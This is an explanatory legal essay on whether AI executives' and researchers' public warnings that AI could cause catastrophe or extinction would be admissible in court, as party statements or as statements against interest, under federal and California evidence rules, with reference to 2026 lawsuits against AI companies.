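# Admissions against interest as a legal model for AI executives' catastrophe claims

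## What does it mean to call an AI executive's warning an admission?

For more than a decade, people who run the leading AI companies, or went on to run them, have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe or end human life. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have said so, and in 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction. A catastrophe claim is a public statement by an AI company's leader or employee that AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Campaigners for stricter regulation, and since 2023 several groups of plaintiffs, treat catastrophe claims as admissions. They take the idea from the law of evidence, the rules about what a court may hear and how it may use it.

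In its simplest form, the argument is that the people who build AI say it may kill us even though they had good reason not to, so we should believe them and act.

In late 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Their announcement, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, alleges that "even the executives developing this technology have warned" of imminent and catastrophic risks. The word "even" implies that the executives have a motive to stay silent, unlike, say, a novelist giving the same warning. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes a statement by Brendan Steinhauser, who heads one of the four groups, complaining that the companies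 keep racing to market AI "that they admit they cannot reliably control".

The argument has three steps, and each needs its own support. The first is that the words bind the speaker, so Amodei, having said that AI might kill everyone, cannot fairly deny it once a plaintiff quotes him. The second is that the words are credible because they hurt the speaker. The third is that they justify action, such as a statute, an injunction or a freeze.

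Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* treats the companies' warnings as grounds for action whether or not they are credible. It doubts that AI will kill everyone, but compares the companies to a neighbour, Tom, who announces that his chemistry experiments could kill everybody in the apartment complex. Even a listener who thinks Tom is lying has reason enough to dial 911. The comparison works because a police visit causes little disruption and the officers can inspect Tom's equipment. Freezing an industry is far more disruptive, and it still matters whether the speaker is believable because nobody can inspect a machine that does not exist yet.

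In Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*, Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at MSU Denver, asks for "a little bit of weight" for insiders because they see the alarming results sooner than the rest of us. This is an argument from expertise, so it would apply just as well to an insider who stood to gain from the warning. It is easy to confuse with the argument that a warning is credible because it goes against the speaker's interest, since an AI executive is both an expert and an interested party.

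The journalist Garrison Lovely came closest to working out an argument from interest, in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024. He reasons that if talk of extinction served the industry, the heads of the richest technology companies would be its loudest promoters, and they are not. Musk was then the only sitting leader of a Big Tech firm who had stated the risk explicitly. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely's evidence shows that the warning is not standard industry sales talk, but not that giving it hurt the people who did so. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), however, reports that when an Anthropic researcher repeated the warning in September 2026, many people took his post for a blunder or for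 calculated fear marketing ahead of a stock-market listing.

Plaintiffs and columnists say that AI executives "warn" or "admit". Lovely does not call the warnings "statements against interest", and that legal phrase, in either of its usual forms, is almost absent from writing about AI leaders. The reasoning behind the phrase is common, though, so its legal meaning is relevant here.

### Hearsay, admissibility and weight

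Hearsay is a statement made outside the current proceeding that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. The law calls the person who made the statement the declarant. If a plaintiff plays a recording of Altman saying in 2015 that AI will probably end the world, to prove that AI is that dangerous, the recording is hearsay and Altman is the declarant. If the plaintiff plays it only to show that an investor in the audience had heard of the danger, the hearsay rule does not apply, because it doesn't matter whether Altman was right. The official notes to the federal rules, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), describe a manufacturer that produced customers' letters of complaint to explain why it had cancelled a dealer's franchise. The letters were relevant because the manufacturer had received them, whether or not the complaints were fair.

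Courts distrust hearsay because it lacks the usual safeguards against unreliable testimony. According to the notes, any witness may misperceive events, misremember them or describe them badly, and some writers add insincerity as a separate danger. The Anglo-American tradition developed three safeguards: the witness takes an oath, appears in person before the judge or jury, and answers the other side's questions in cross-examination, which now matters most. Amodei's much-quoted figure of 25 percent had none of these protections. He gave it to an interviewer at a conference, and no opposing lawyer pressed him on how he had reached it or why it was not 5 percent.

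According to the notes, nobody wants to exclude all hearsay. Some out-of-court statements are better evidence than much sworn testimony, and others, though weaker than testimony, may be the only evidence available. The drafters considered letting judges assess each statement case by case but rejected the idea, partly because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict. They kept the common law's general ban on hearsay, with a list of exceptions.

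The exceptions settle admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear the evidence. The jurors, or a judge sitting without them, decide its weight, which is how much it counts. The notes quote a scholar who found it "altogether atypical, extraordinary" for a judge to exclude evidence because he does not believe it. Admissibility does not settle sufficiency either. A Senate committee commenting on the rule for witnesses' earlier statements said that if such a statement was the only evidence, a judge might rightly dismiss the case before it reached the jury.

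If a court admits Amodei's 25 percent estimate into evidence, jurors may consider it and decide how much weight to give it, if any. A headline saying that a judge had "accepted" the warning as evidence would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that the judge agreed with the warning.

### Two doctrines under one phrase

"Admission against interest" runs together two doctrines that get past the hearsay rule in different ways:

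- A party admission is a party's own statement that its opponent offers against it.
- A statement against interest is a statement by someone who cannot now testify, so damaging to that person at the time that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it.

The rule on party admissions is based on fairness between opponents. According to the federal notes, courts admit these statements as a result of the adversary system, and the party offering them need not show that they are trustworthy. The reasoning is that a litigant can hardly object that he had no chance to cross-examine himself, and if he spoke loosely, he can explain that on the stand. The doctrine of statements against interest is based on reliability, under the assumption in the notes that people generally don't say things that damage them unless they have good reason to think those things are true.

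A statement can satisfy either doctrine without satisfying the other. A company's boast about its product qualifies as a party admission if an opponent offers it as evidence against the company. According to the notes, when an opponent offers a party's own words, "there is no occasion to inquire whether it is against interest". Conversely, if a bookkeeper wrote down a debt he owed and has since died, a court may admit his note as a statement against interest in a lawsuit between two strangers.

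The drafters of the federal evidence rules tried to end this confusion in 2011 by replacing the word "admissions" in the heading with "an opposing party's statement." They explained that a statement could fall under the rule even if it "admitted" nothing and was not against the speaker's interest when made, and that the old word invited confusion with the exception for declarations against interest. The popular argument about AI depends on that confusion. It takes the idea that the speaker must answer for his words from the rule on party admissions, and the idea that the words are probably true from the exception for statements against interest. Getting Amodei's sentence before a jury as a party admission does not show that it is reliable. Even "bind" is too strong a word for the rule's effect on the speaker, since a party may ordinarily explain or contradict what it said out of court. Neither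 doctrine bears on the step from belief to action.

### What the speakers said, and where

Under either doctrine, the exact words, the occasion and the speaker's position at the time all matter. Several of the best-known quotations have changed as people repeated them.

The wording of Altman's warning has shifted most. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported it the same day, from an on-stage interview at a conference held by Airbnb. Later versions are longer. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* and Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* quote him as saying that AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". The campaign group ControlAI prints the long version without "sort of" and dates it to July 2015, which cannot be right because Galef (2015), in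 *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, had already quoted the remark on 6 June. As Tom's Guide complains, people usually leave out the second half, about the great companies that will arise in the meantime. A class action against OpenAI in 2023 quoted both halves, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, while CBS News, reporting on the 2026 suit, quotes only the part about the end of the world.

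The tone of the remark is also in dispute. Shin (2023), in a profile for Fortune, thought it was "at least partially in jest", and TechRadar says that Altman was joking. Yet in the same interview Altman said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. A few months earlier, in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The blog post is better evidence of his considered opinion in 2015, because he wrote it at leisure and nobody has suggested that it was a joke. When he wrote it, he was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

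The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 is easier to trace, since it is one sentence with names underneath. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes it in full and notes that it does not specify the risks, their severity or who should deal with them. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* stresses that nobody forced them to sign. The sentence is worded as a recommendation about priorities, and it assumes a risk of extinction without saying how large that risk is.

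Musk's 2023 statement is the most poorly sourced of the set. ControlAI quotes a sentence and gives the month, but doesn't say on what occasion he said it. A lawyer would want the recording before relying on it.

Axios, which staged the event where Amodei gave his 25 percent figure, produced two accounts of it that day. Its article *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he was answering a question about his "p(doom)", which it explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity, and that he said he hated the term. Axios' social-media post, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, describes the question as one about AI ending "in disaster". Amodei had used the number before. ControlAI reports that he said in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, on the scale of human civilization, might be between 10 and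 25 percent.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* brings together the employees' posts of September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic when he wrote his. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who replied in support, still worked there. Their work involved making AI systems follow human intentions and supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors.

| Speaker and role at the time | Date and occasion | Words | Source |
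|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of Y Combinator | By 6 June 2015; interview on stage at Airbnb's Open Air conference | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though meanwhile "there'll be great companies" | Weinberger; Galef |
| Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic) and Hassabis (Google DeepMind), all chief executives, with hundreds of others | 30 May 2023; the Center for AI Safety's open statement | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | DW; The New York Times |
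| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founder of OpenAI | February 2023; occasion unconfirmed | "One of the biggest risks to the future of civilization is AI." | ControlAI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 17 September 2025; interview at the Axios AI+ DC Summit | "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly"; he put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75% | Axios; TechRadar |
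| Jacob Coxon, researcher, just resigned from Anthropic | By 9 September 2026; post on X | AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment-science lead at Anthropic | By 9 September 2026; reply to Coxon | "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"; his own estimate was ">10% within the next decade" | Axios |
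| Samuel Marks, scalable-oversight lead at Anthropic | September 2026; added in support of Coxon | "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | Axios |

Hubinger wrote that the chance was "more than" 10%, but CBS News, without naming him, reports that an Anthropic employee put it at 10%.

Coxon and Marks, unlike Altman in 2015, mostly report what other people think. Coxon adds that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press have expressed fear to him in private. In court, his post and the private remarks it reports would be hearsay within hearsay, and a plaintiff who offered the post for its truth would have to overcome the hearsay rule for both. The same caution makes sense outside court, because even a reader who believes Coxon is sincere has only his word for what the executives told him.

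Some later claims were made in more formal settings. On 5 October 2026 Coxon told the New York City Council that he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* also quotes Morgan Dwyer, who appeared for OpenAI at the same hearing. When asked whether anyone could put a number on the risk, Dwyer said it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable."

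## Would a court admit the warnings as statements of an opposing party?

A court would probably admit most of the warnings against the people who made them, and many against their companies. The main doubts concern Altman's 2015 remark, which he made before OpenAI existed, and the posts by Anthropic's employees, which a federal court would admit more readily than a California court.

In federal cases the governing provision is Rule 801(d)(2). Its current text, *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, gives a plaintiff five routes past the hearsay rule, lettered A to E:

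- **A.** The party made the statement itself, as an individual or as somebody's representative.
- **B.** Somebody else made the statement, and the party showed that it adopted the statement or believed it.
- **C.** The party authorised the speaker to make a statement on the subject.
- **D.** The speaker was the party's agent or employee, was talking about something within the scope of the job, and still held the job at the time.
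- **E.** The speaker was the party's co-conspirator, and spoke during the conspiracy and in order to further it.

These routes work only for statements that a party offers against its opponent, so Anthropic cannot use them to show a jury its own reassuring blog posts. But if a plaintiff quotes only part of a remark, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 and section 356 of California's Evidence Code usually let the defendant introduce the rest. OpenAI could add the part about "great companies" to a quotation about the end of the world, and Anthropic could add that Amodei gave a 75 percent chance of a good outcome along with his 25 percent chance of a bad one.

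The route a plaintiff needs depends on whom she has sued, because a company and its chief executive are separate parties. The four nonprofits in San Francisco sued only companies, as the caption of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) shows, so they have to attribute Altman's words to OpenAI. Kristie Carrier, who is suing over the death of Alice Carrier, named Altman as a defendant in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Neither the federal hearsay rule nor California's would stop her from quoting anything he has ever said, in any job, but she would still have to explain how a remark about the end of the world is relevant to one person's death.

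Route E is unlikely to matter. A Senate committee understood it to cover partners in a joint venture even where nobody has alleged a conspiracy, but a public warning about a product does not further a joint plan to build it. A plaintiff could allege that the companies exaggerated the danger together to win regulation that suited them. That would mean arguing that the warnings were false, which doesn't help a plaintiff who wants the court to believe them.

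For routes C, D and E, the judge first has to find that the relationship existed. The judge must consider the statement itself but cannot rely on it alone. The committee notes reprinted with *Rule 801. Definitions* (2010), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, mention the speaker's identity, the context and any corroboration as further evidence. Nobody will dispute that Amodei runs Anthropic, but if the owner of an anonymous account claims to be an OpenAI engineer, the judge would need evidence beyond that claim.

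### Why the rule has so few conditions

None of the five routes requires that the statement hurt the speaker. The nonprofits quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as writing that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence". This statement does Meta little damage, but it qualifies as easily as a confession would.

The speaker needs no first-hand knowledge either, and the statement can be an opinion. A witness in court may normally describe only what he saw or heard, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. If an ordinary witness tried to testify that civilization has a one-in-four chance of going badly wrong, the other side would object, and an expert would have to explain the method behind the number. Neither objection applies to Amodei's 25 percent when a plaintiff offers it against his company. The drafters intended this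 latitude, writing that party statements had long been free from these restrictions, that people seemed satisfied with the results, and that admitting them this way therefore deserved "generous treatment". They even allowed that a party might adopt a statement without knowing its contents, by saying that the person who made it "is a reliable person and knows what he is talking about".

Lawyers explain this leniency partly by the adversary system, since nobody needs to cross-examine himself, and partly by the principle that people are responsible for their words as well as their acts. The drafters likewise described the five routes as cases where a party's responsibility for a statement is enough to justify admitting it.

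Which explanation is right makes no difference when the speaker is the defendant, but it does when a company has to answer for an employee. Anthropic did not write Evan Hubinger's post, and questioning him would not amount to questioning itself. A treatise chapter, *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*, concedes that the cross-examination argument fails for statements by other people, such as co-conspirators. Responsibility is a better explanation, because a company chooses its staff and profits from their work. But it does not fully explain why the company stops answering for what an employee says on the day he resigns, when he knows the same things he knew the day before. According to a companion chapter, *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, courts exclude statements by disgruntled former employees as unreliable. The drafters adopted route D partly because the older law was losing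 "valuable and helpful evidence". So the treatment of employees reflects some concern for reliability, although judges applying route D do not check whether a particular statement is reliable.

In most lawsuits the lack of conditions probably does little harm. A driver who says after a crash that he had been drinking is talking about something he knows, and saying so is against his interest. A forecast about AI differs at least in that the speaker can't yet know whether it is true, but the rule will admit it on the same terms as the driver's confession. When the drafters dropped the word "admissions" in 2011, they said they intended no change in how the rule applies.

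### A remark made before the company existed

OpenAI did not yet exist when Altman wrote his blog post and gave his interview in 2015, so it could not have authorised or employed him. Routes C and D therefore fail against the company. The rule on successors, which was added later, does not help either, because OpenAI did not inherit its liabilities from Altman or Y Combinator. The remaining route is adoption, route B, which would apply if OpenAI had republished the blog post as a statement of its own views. Hiring Altman is not the same as endorsing everything he had written.

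The nonprofits' lawyers seem to have noticed the difficulty, since they attribute the 2015 remark to "OpenAI's now-CEO". They also quote Altman as saying that he preps for survival partly because AI might attack us, citing a New Yorker profile from October 2016, ten months after OpenAI's founding. To use that statement against OpenAI, they would have to establish when he said it and what position he held at the time.

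A Hawaii plaintiff who is suing OpenAI in federal court concedes, in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, that Altman "was probably joking" in his remark about AI ending the world. The hearsay rule would not exclude a joke, because it covers only assertions, and the drafters wrote that nothing is an assertion unless the speaker intends one. But if Altman was joking, the remark is hardly evidence that AI will end the world.

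A plaintiff can avoid most of this trouble by offering the 2015 words only to show what Altman knew, or by using a statement that is easier to admit, such as Morgan Dwyer's answer to the New York City Council. Dwyer appeared there for OpenAI to speak on the subject, so route C easily applies.

### Chief executives in interviews

Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate while he was running Anthropic, in answer to a question about the technology the company makes. Anthropic could argue that he was giving a personal view. That argument might be worth considering under route C, which depends on what the company authorised him to say. It fails under route D, because that rule requires only that the subject fall within the speaker's job.

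Musk's remarks would be harder to admit against SpaceX than his position there suggests. The nonprofits use two of them against the company. In 2014 he said that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, he told Fox News in 2023 that AI could bring "civilization destruction". He was chief executive of SpaceX both times, but it was then a rocket and satellite company, and it is doubtful that the dangers of AI fell within the scope of running it. He did not announce xAI until July 2023.

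The plaintiffs also have to prove that the executives said these things. The nonprofits cite a 2024 article from a Stanford economics institute for Altman's remark and a Yahoo News story for Amodei's figure. A complaint can rest on press reports, but at trial a reporter's account of what Altman said is itself hearsay, so a plaintiff would want a recording, a witness who heard him, or Altman's own acknowledgement under questioning.

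Company documents cause fewer problems. According to the nonprofits, Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement of November 2026, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". No one can dismiss that as the chief executive's personal speculation. But the warning is about how bad an incident could be, and Anthropic gave no probability in the words quoted.

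### One sentence with many signatures

A person who signs a statement drafted by someone else clearly adopts it. The Center for AI Safety drafted the 2023 sentence about extinction, and each signatory adopted it under route B by signing. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were running AI companies when they signed, and the subject was within the scope of their jobs, so a plaintiff could also use each signature against the signatory's own company under route D.

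It is less clear what they adopted. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, also signed. Two days after publication, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said he had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had not paid enough attention to the word "extinction".

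Schneier's reading strains the wording, since a person can hardly mitigate "the risk of extinction from AI" if there is no such risk. But it is not absurd, because many people want governments to prepare for pandemics without expecting one to kill everybody. If Altman testified that he too had read the sentence as a comparison, the court would still admit his signature as evidence against him, and the jury would decide whether to believe his explanation. His 2015 blog post would make it hard to believe, as would Amodei's 25 percent figure if Amodei tried the same explanation. Neither could simply offer Schneier's post as evidence, because it is an out-of-court statement by someone who is not an opposing party. The post is also weak evidence of what Altman meant by signing.

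Schneier also quotes three researchers, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. If the researchers were right, the signatures are weak evidence of an imminent danger, which someone asking for a freeze in 2026 would want to prove.

### Employees who post their own estimates

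Under the older common law, Hubinger's post would probably have been inadmissible against Anthropic. Many courts admitted an employee's words against the employer only if the employee had "speaking authority", meaning that his job included speaking for the employer. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and says he should not have been drinking. His employer had hired him to drive, not to speak for the company, so his statement was inadmissible against it. The drafters of the federal rule observed that few employers hire people to make damaging statements.

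Route D reverses that result when the statement concerns the employee's work. What the driver said about his accident is admissible against the trucking company, but his views on a securities investigation into its accounts would not be. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so his estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans is clearly about his work. The same post from someone in Anthropic's payroll department would not qualify. Hubinger's post qualifies even though he offered the number as his own and nobody at Anthropic asked him for it.

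Jacob Coxon's post is different because he had already resigned. A plaintiff might argue that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, adopted Coxon's words by agreeing with them, and that this agreement counts against the company. A court could accept this argument for the part Hubinger endorsed. It is less likely to accept that Anthropic adopted the posts by failing to contradict them. Silence counts as agreement when a person would naturally have protested, but a company has many reasons not to argue with its researchers in public, including advice from its lawyers.

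Coxon's testimony may be more valuable as evidence than his post. If he testified that executives had expressed fear to him in private, the other side could cross-examine him about whether the conversations took place. The executives' own words would be admissible against Anthropic under route D, which covers remarks inside a company as well as public ones. Internal emails would be admissible the same way.

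### Mergers and changes of name

Since December 2024 the federal rule has covered some successors. If a party's claim, defence or potential liability comes directly from the speaker or the speaker's principal (usually an employer), statements that were admissible against the speaker or principal are also admissible against the party. In the drafters' example, an estate sues over injuries to someone who has died, and the defendant can use the dead person's statements because the estate "stands in the shoes" of the deceased. The rule does not cover statements made after the rights or obligations have passed to the successor. It also does not let an employee's statements be used against a company's successor if they were admissible only against the employee personally, for instance because he had already left the company when he spoke.

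xAI's history in 2026 shows how awkward this could become. According to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026), a Nevada filing of 2 February completed the merger, and public records list SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings. In July the business took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The nonprofits sued SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

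A new name makes no difference, because the party is the same, but a merger might. If either defendant took over xAI's liabilities, and somebody sued in federal court over harm that xAI had done, the provision on successors would fit well. It may not cover the nonprofits' request for an injunction against future development, because they complain about what the defendants are doing now. That liability is the defendants' own and may not derive from xAI. The nonprofits' safest course would be to rely on what Musk has said since the merger and to show that he speaks for the two entities they have sued.

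OpenAI's restructuring looks simpler. Carrier describes OpenAI Group PBC (a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose) as the former OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and OpenAI Foundation as the former OpenAI, Inc. The Florida Attorney General, who has also sued, describes the foundation the same way. If that is right, the entities have only changed their names, and a plaintiff would not need the provision on successors. The plaintiff would still have to show which entity Altman was speaking for in, say, May 2023.

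### California's narrower rule

The San Francisco suit is in a state court, so California's Evidence Code governs it. The code will also govern the case that California's attorney general filed in the same court four days later, which the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California classes party statements as exceptions to the hearsay rule, whereas the federal rules define them as "not hearsay", but the label has no practical effect. Three sections matter most:

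- **Section 1220** admits a person's own statement against that person when he is a party, whether he spoke for himself or as a representative. It matches route A.
- **Section 1221** admits a statement that the party has adopted, by words or conduct, "with knowledge of the content". It is slightly narrower than route B, under which a party can occasionally adopt words without knowing exactly what they are.
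- **Section 1222** admits a statement by someone whom the party authorised to make statements "for him" on the subject. The plaintiff must offer enough evidence of that authority, though the judge may let her supply it later.

California has no general equivalent of route D, so an employee's statement is not admissible against the employer merely because it concerns his work. The employee must have had express or implied authority to speak for the company, which is easier to infer the more senior he is. Amodei has that authority on almost anything to do with Anthropic's business. Whether Hubinger has it is less clear. The nonprofits could argue that a research lead speaks for the company about his field, and Anthropic could reply that it did not authorise him to answer a former colleague on X. Anthropic's argument is probably stronger. The word "for" in section 1222 may also exclude remarks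 that an employee makes only to his employer. The federal drafters found the word ambiguous and wrote route C broadly enough to cover such remarks.

None of the three sections has a counterpart to the federal provision on successors, but a separate section, 1224, covers some cases in which a party's liability depends on the speaker's liability.

| Words | Offered against | Federal court | California court |
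|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2015 remark | Altman himself | Admissible (A) | Admissible (1220) |
| Altman's 2015 remark | OpenAI | Probably not, unless OpenAI adopted it | Probably not, unless OpenAI adopted it |
| Amodei's 25 percent | Anthropic | Admissible (D, probably C) | Very likely admissible (1222) |
| Altman's signature on the 2023 sentence | OpenAI | Admissible (B, then D) | Probably admissible, if he signed with authority to speak for OpenAI |
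| Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" | Anthropic | Probably admissible (D) | Doubtful (1222) |
| Coxon's post after resigning | Anthropic | No, except perhaps what Hubinger adopted | Probably not |

The nonprofits could get around the problem with Hubinger by calling him as a witness. If he repeats his estimate, they have it as testimony, subject to the usual limits on opinion. If he plays it down, section 1235 of the code lets the court treat his earlier, inconsistent post as evidence that what he wrote was true. A federal court could do this only if he had made the earlier statement under oath.

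### Whose words count against whom

A court admits an opposing party's statement only against the party to whom the law attributes it. Amodei's 25 percent estimate is evidence against Anthropic but not against Google or Meta, and either of them could ask the court to say so. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to the attorney general's suit by arguing that it seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. A plaintiff could use that statement against OpenAI, because Pusateri's job is to speak for the company, but not against the other labs.

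The nonprofits attribute the warnings to the defendants collectively. "Defendants tell us" that the technology is catastrophically risky, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund, and "they assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disaster. But in the paragraphs about individual companies, the only odds come from Amodei. For Google, the nonprofits cite a DeepMind paper on severe harms, including some that could "permanently destroy humanity", and for Meta they cite Zuckerberg's concerns. In California, a judge decides claims under the unfair competition law without a jury, so the judge alone would have to keep five sets of statements separate.

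### What the other side can do

Even a statement that the hearsay rule allows has to be relevant, and judges can exclude relevant evidence that would mislead or inflame a jury. In the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI, the judge stopped discussion of the risk that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. A relevance objection would be much weaker in the San Francisco suit, which is about the danger of AI, whereas the Musk case was about OpenAI's corporate history.

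Even after a court admits the statements, Anthropic can contest them. Amodei could testify that by "really, really badly" he meant many outcomes short of extinction, that he offered the 25 percent figure as a rough expression of uncertainty, or that he has since changed his mind. Plaintiffs could then ask him what else he meant and when he changed his mind. Only a formal concession in the lawsuit itself, known as a judicial admission, would settle the point. Without one, Anthropic can agree that its chief executive said 25 percent and still call an expert to testify that he was wrong.

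## Were the warnings against the speakers' interest when they were made?

Most of the warnings were not against the speakers' interest by the standard that courts apply. Altman's remark in 2015 did him almost no harm, and the executives who signed the sentence about extinction in 2023 stood to gain from it as well as lose. By late 2026 a warning could do its speaker real financial harm, but a federal court would still refuse to treat it as a statement against interest while the speaker was able to testify.

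A plaintiff suing Anthropic doesn't need this exception to quote Amodei, because the rule on party statements already lets her use his words against the company. The exception would help where that rule doesn't apply, because a statement against interest can be used against anybody. In principle, it could get Altman's 2015 remark into a case against OpenAI, or Amodei's 25 percent into a case against Google. Campaigners instead want to use the exception's assumption that people who speak against their own interest are probably telling the truth.

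### What the exception requires

The federal exception is Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3). Under the current text of *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, a statement qualifies if it was so damaging to the speaker's interests when he made it that a reasonable person in his position would have made it only if he believed it to be true. The statement can threaten his money or property, undermine his claim against someone else, or expose him to civil or criminal liability.

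Whether a statement was against the speaker's interest matters only if the speaker is unavailable as a witness. *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence*, in the U.S. Code, lists five ways to be unavailable. A privilege may excuse the speaker from testifying, or he may refuse to testify despite a court order. He may testify that he doesn't remember the subject. He may be dead or too ill to testify. Or the party offering his statement may be unable to bring him to court or obtain his testimony in some other way.

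Altman, Amodei and Musk are alive, and a court can order them to testify. Demis Hassabis is harder to summon because he works in London, but a plaintiff would still have to try to question him there before a judge would call him unavailable. Forgetting is the most likely way for any of them to count as unavailable. If Altman testified that he did not remember what he said at an Airbnb conference in 2015, he would be unavailable on that subject unless the judge did not believe him.

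The drafters required that the speaker be unavailable to testify because they preferred testimony on the stand to hearsay, and good hearsay to losing the evidence altogether. So if a court wants to know whether Amodei thinks AI is dangerous, and how he arrived at his number, the preferred evidence is his own testimony. A Senate committee thought there was a good case for dropping the requirement for statements against interest, but Congress kept it.

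The exception also requires the speaker to know the matter first hand, which the rule on party statements does not. A bookkeeper who records a debt knows whether he owes the money. Nobody has first-hand knowledge of whether AI will end the world. Amodei does have first-hand knowledge of his own opinion, so even a warning that ruined him would prove only that he meant it. Whether he was right would depend on his judgment, and a statement against interest is not evidence of good judgment.

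The judge asks what a reasonable person in the speaker's place would have done, not what the speaker actually thought. A joke fails this test because a reasonable person may make one without believing it. If a judge took Altman's 2015 remark as a joke, as Shin partly did, then even if the remark had been against his interest, that would not be evidence that he believed it.

The words "when made" mean that later events don't count. Plaintiffs quoted Altman's remark against OpenAI in 2023 and again in 2026, and it has probably given the company's lawyers some trouble, but he made it before OpenAI existed.

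In a criminal case, a statement that tends to expose the speaker to criminal liability must also be supported by corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. Some courts had refused to consider any evidence beyond the statement and its setting, but a 2024 amendment requires judges to weigh any other evidence that supports or undermines it. If a stranger has confessed, for example, the judge must consider his motives and whether anything places him near the crime. This requirement doesn't apply to the suits by the four nonprofits, by Kristie Carrier and by California's attorney general, because they are civil.

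### From money to prison to shame

For most of its history, the hearsay exception covered only financial and property interests. In *The Sussex Peerage Case* (1844), the Duke of Sussex's son claimed his late father's title. The duke, a son of George III, had married Lady Augusta Murray in Rome in 1793 without the king's consent, and the Royal Marriages Act made such marriages void. The son offered evidence that the English clergyman who performed the ceremony, by then also dead, had told his own son about it. The House of Lords refused to hear this evidence. The clergyman may well have feared prosecution for his part in the wedding, but the Lords held that such a fear was not the kind of interest that counted.

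The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Donnelly v. United States* (1913). Donnelly, who had been convicted of murder, wanted to show that another man, Joe Dick, had confessed to the killing before dying. The Court excluded the confession because the interest it damaged was not financial. Justice Holmes dissented, writing that "no other statement is so much against interest as a confession of murder".

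Sixty years later, in *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), the Court criticised what it called "this materialistic limitation". Chambers was on trial for a murder that another man, McDonald, had confessed to three friends on separate occasions. Mississippi recognised only statements against financial interest, so the trial judge would not let the friends testify. He also stopped Chambers from cross-examining McDonald, who had retracted a written confession. The Court held that the two rulings together had denied Chambers a fair trial, though it did not order the states to rewrite their rules.

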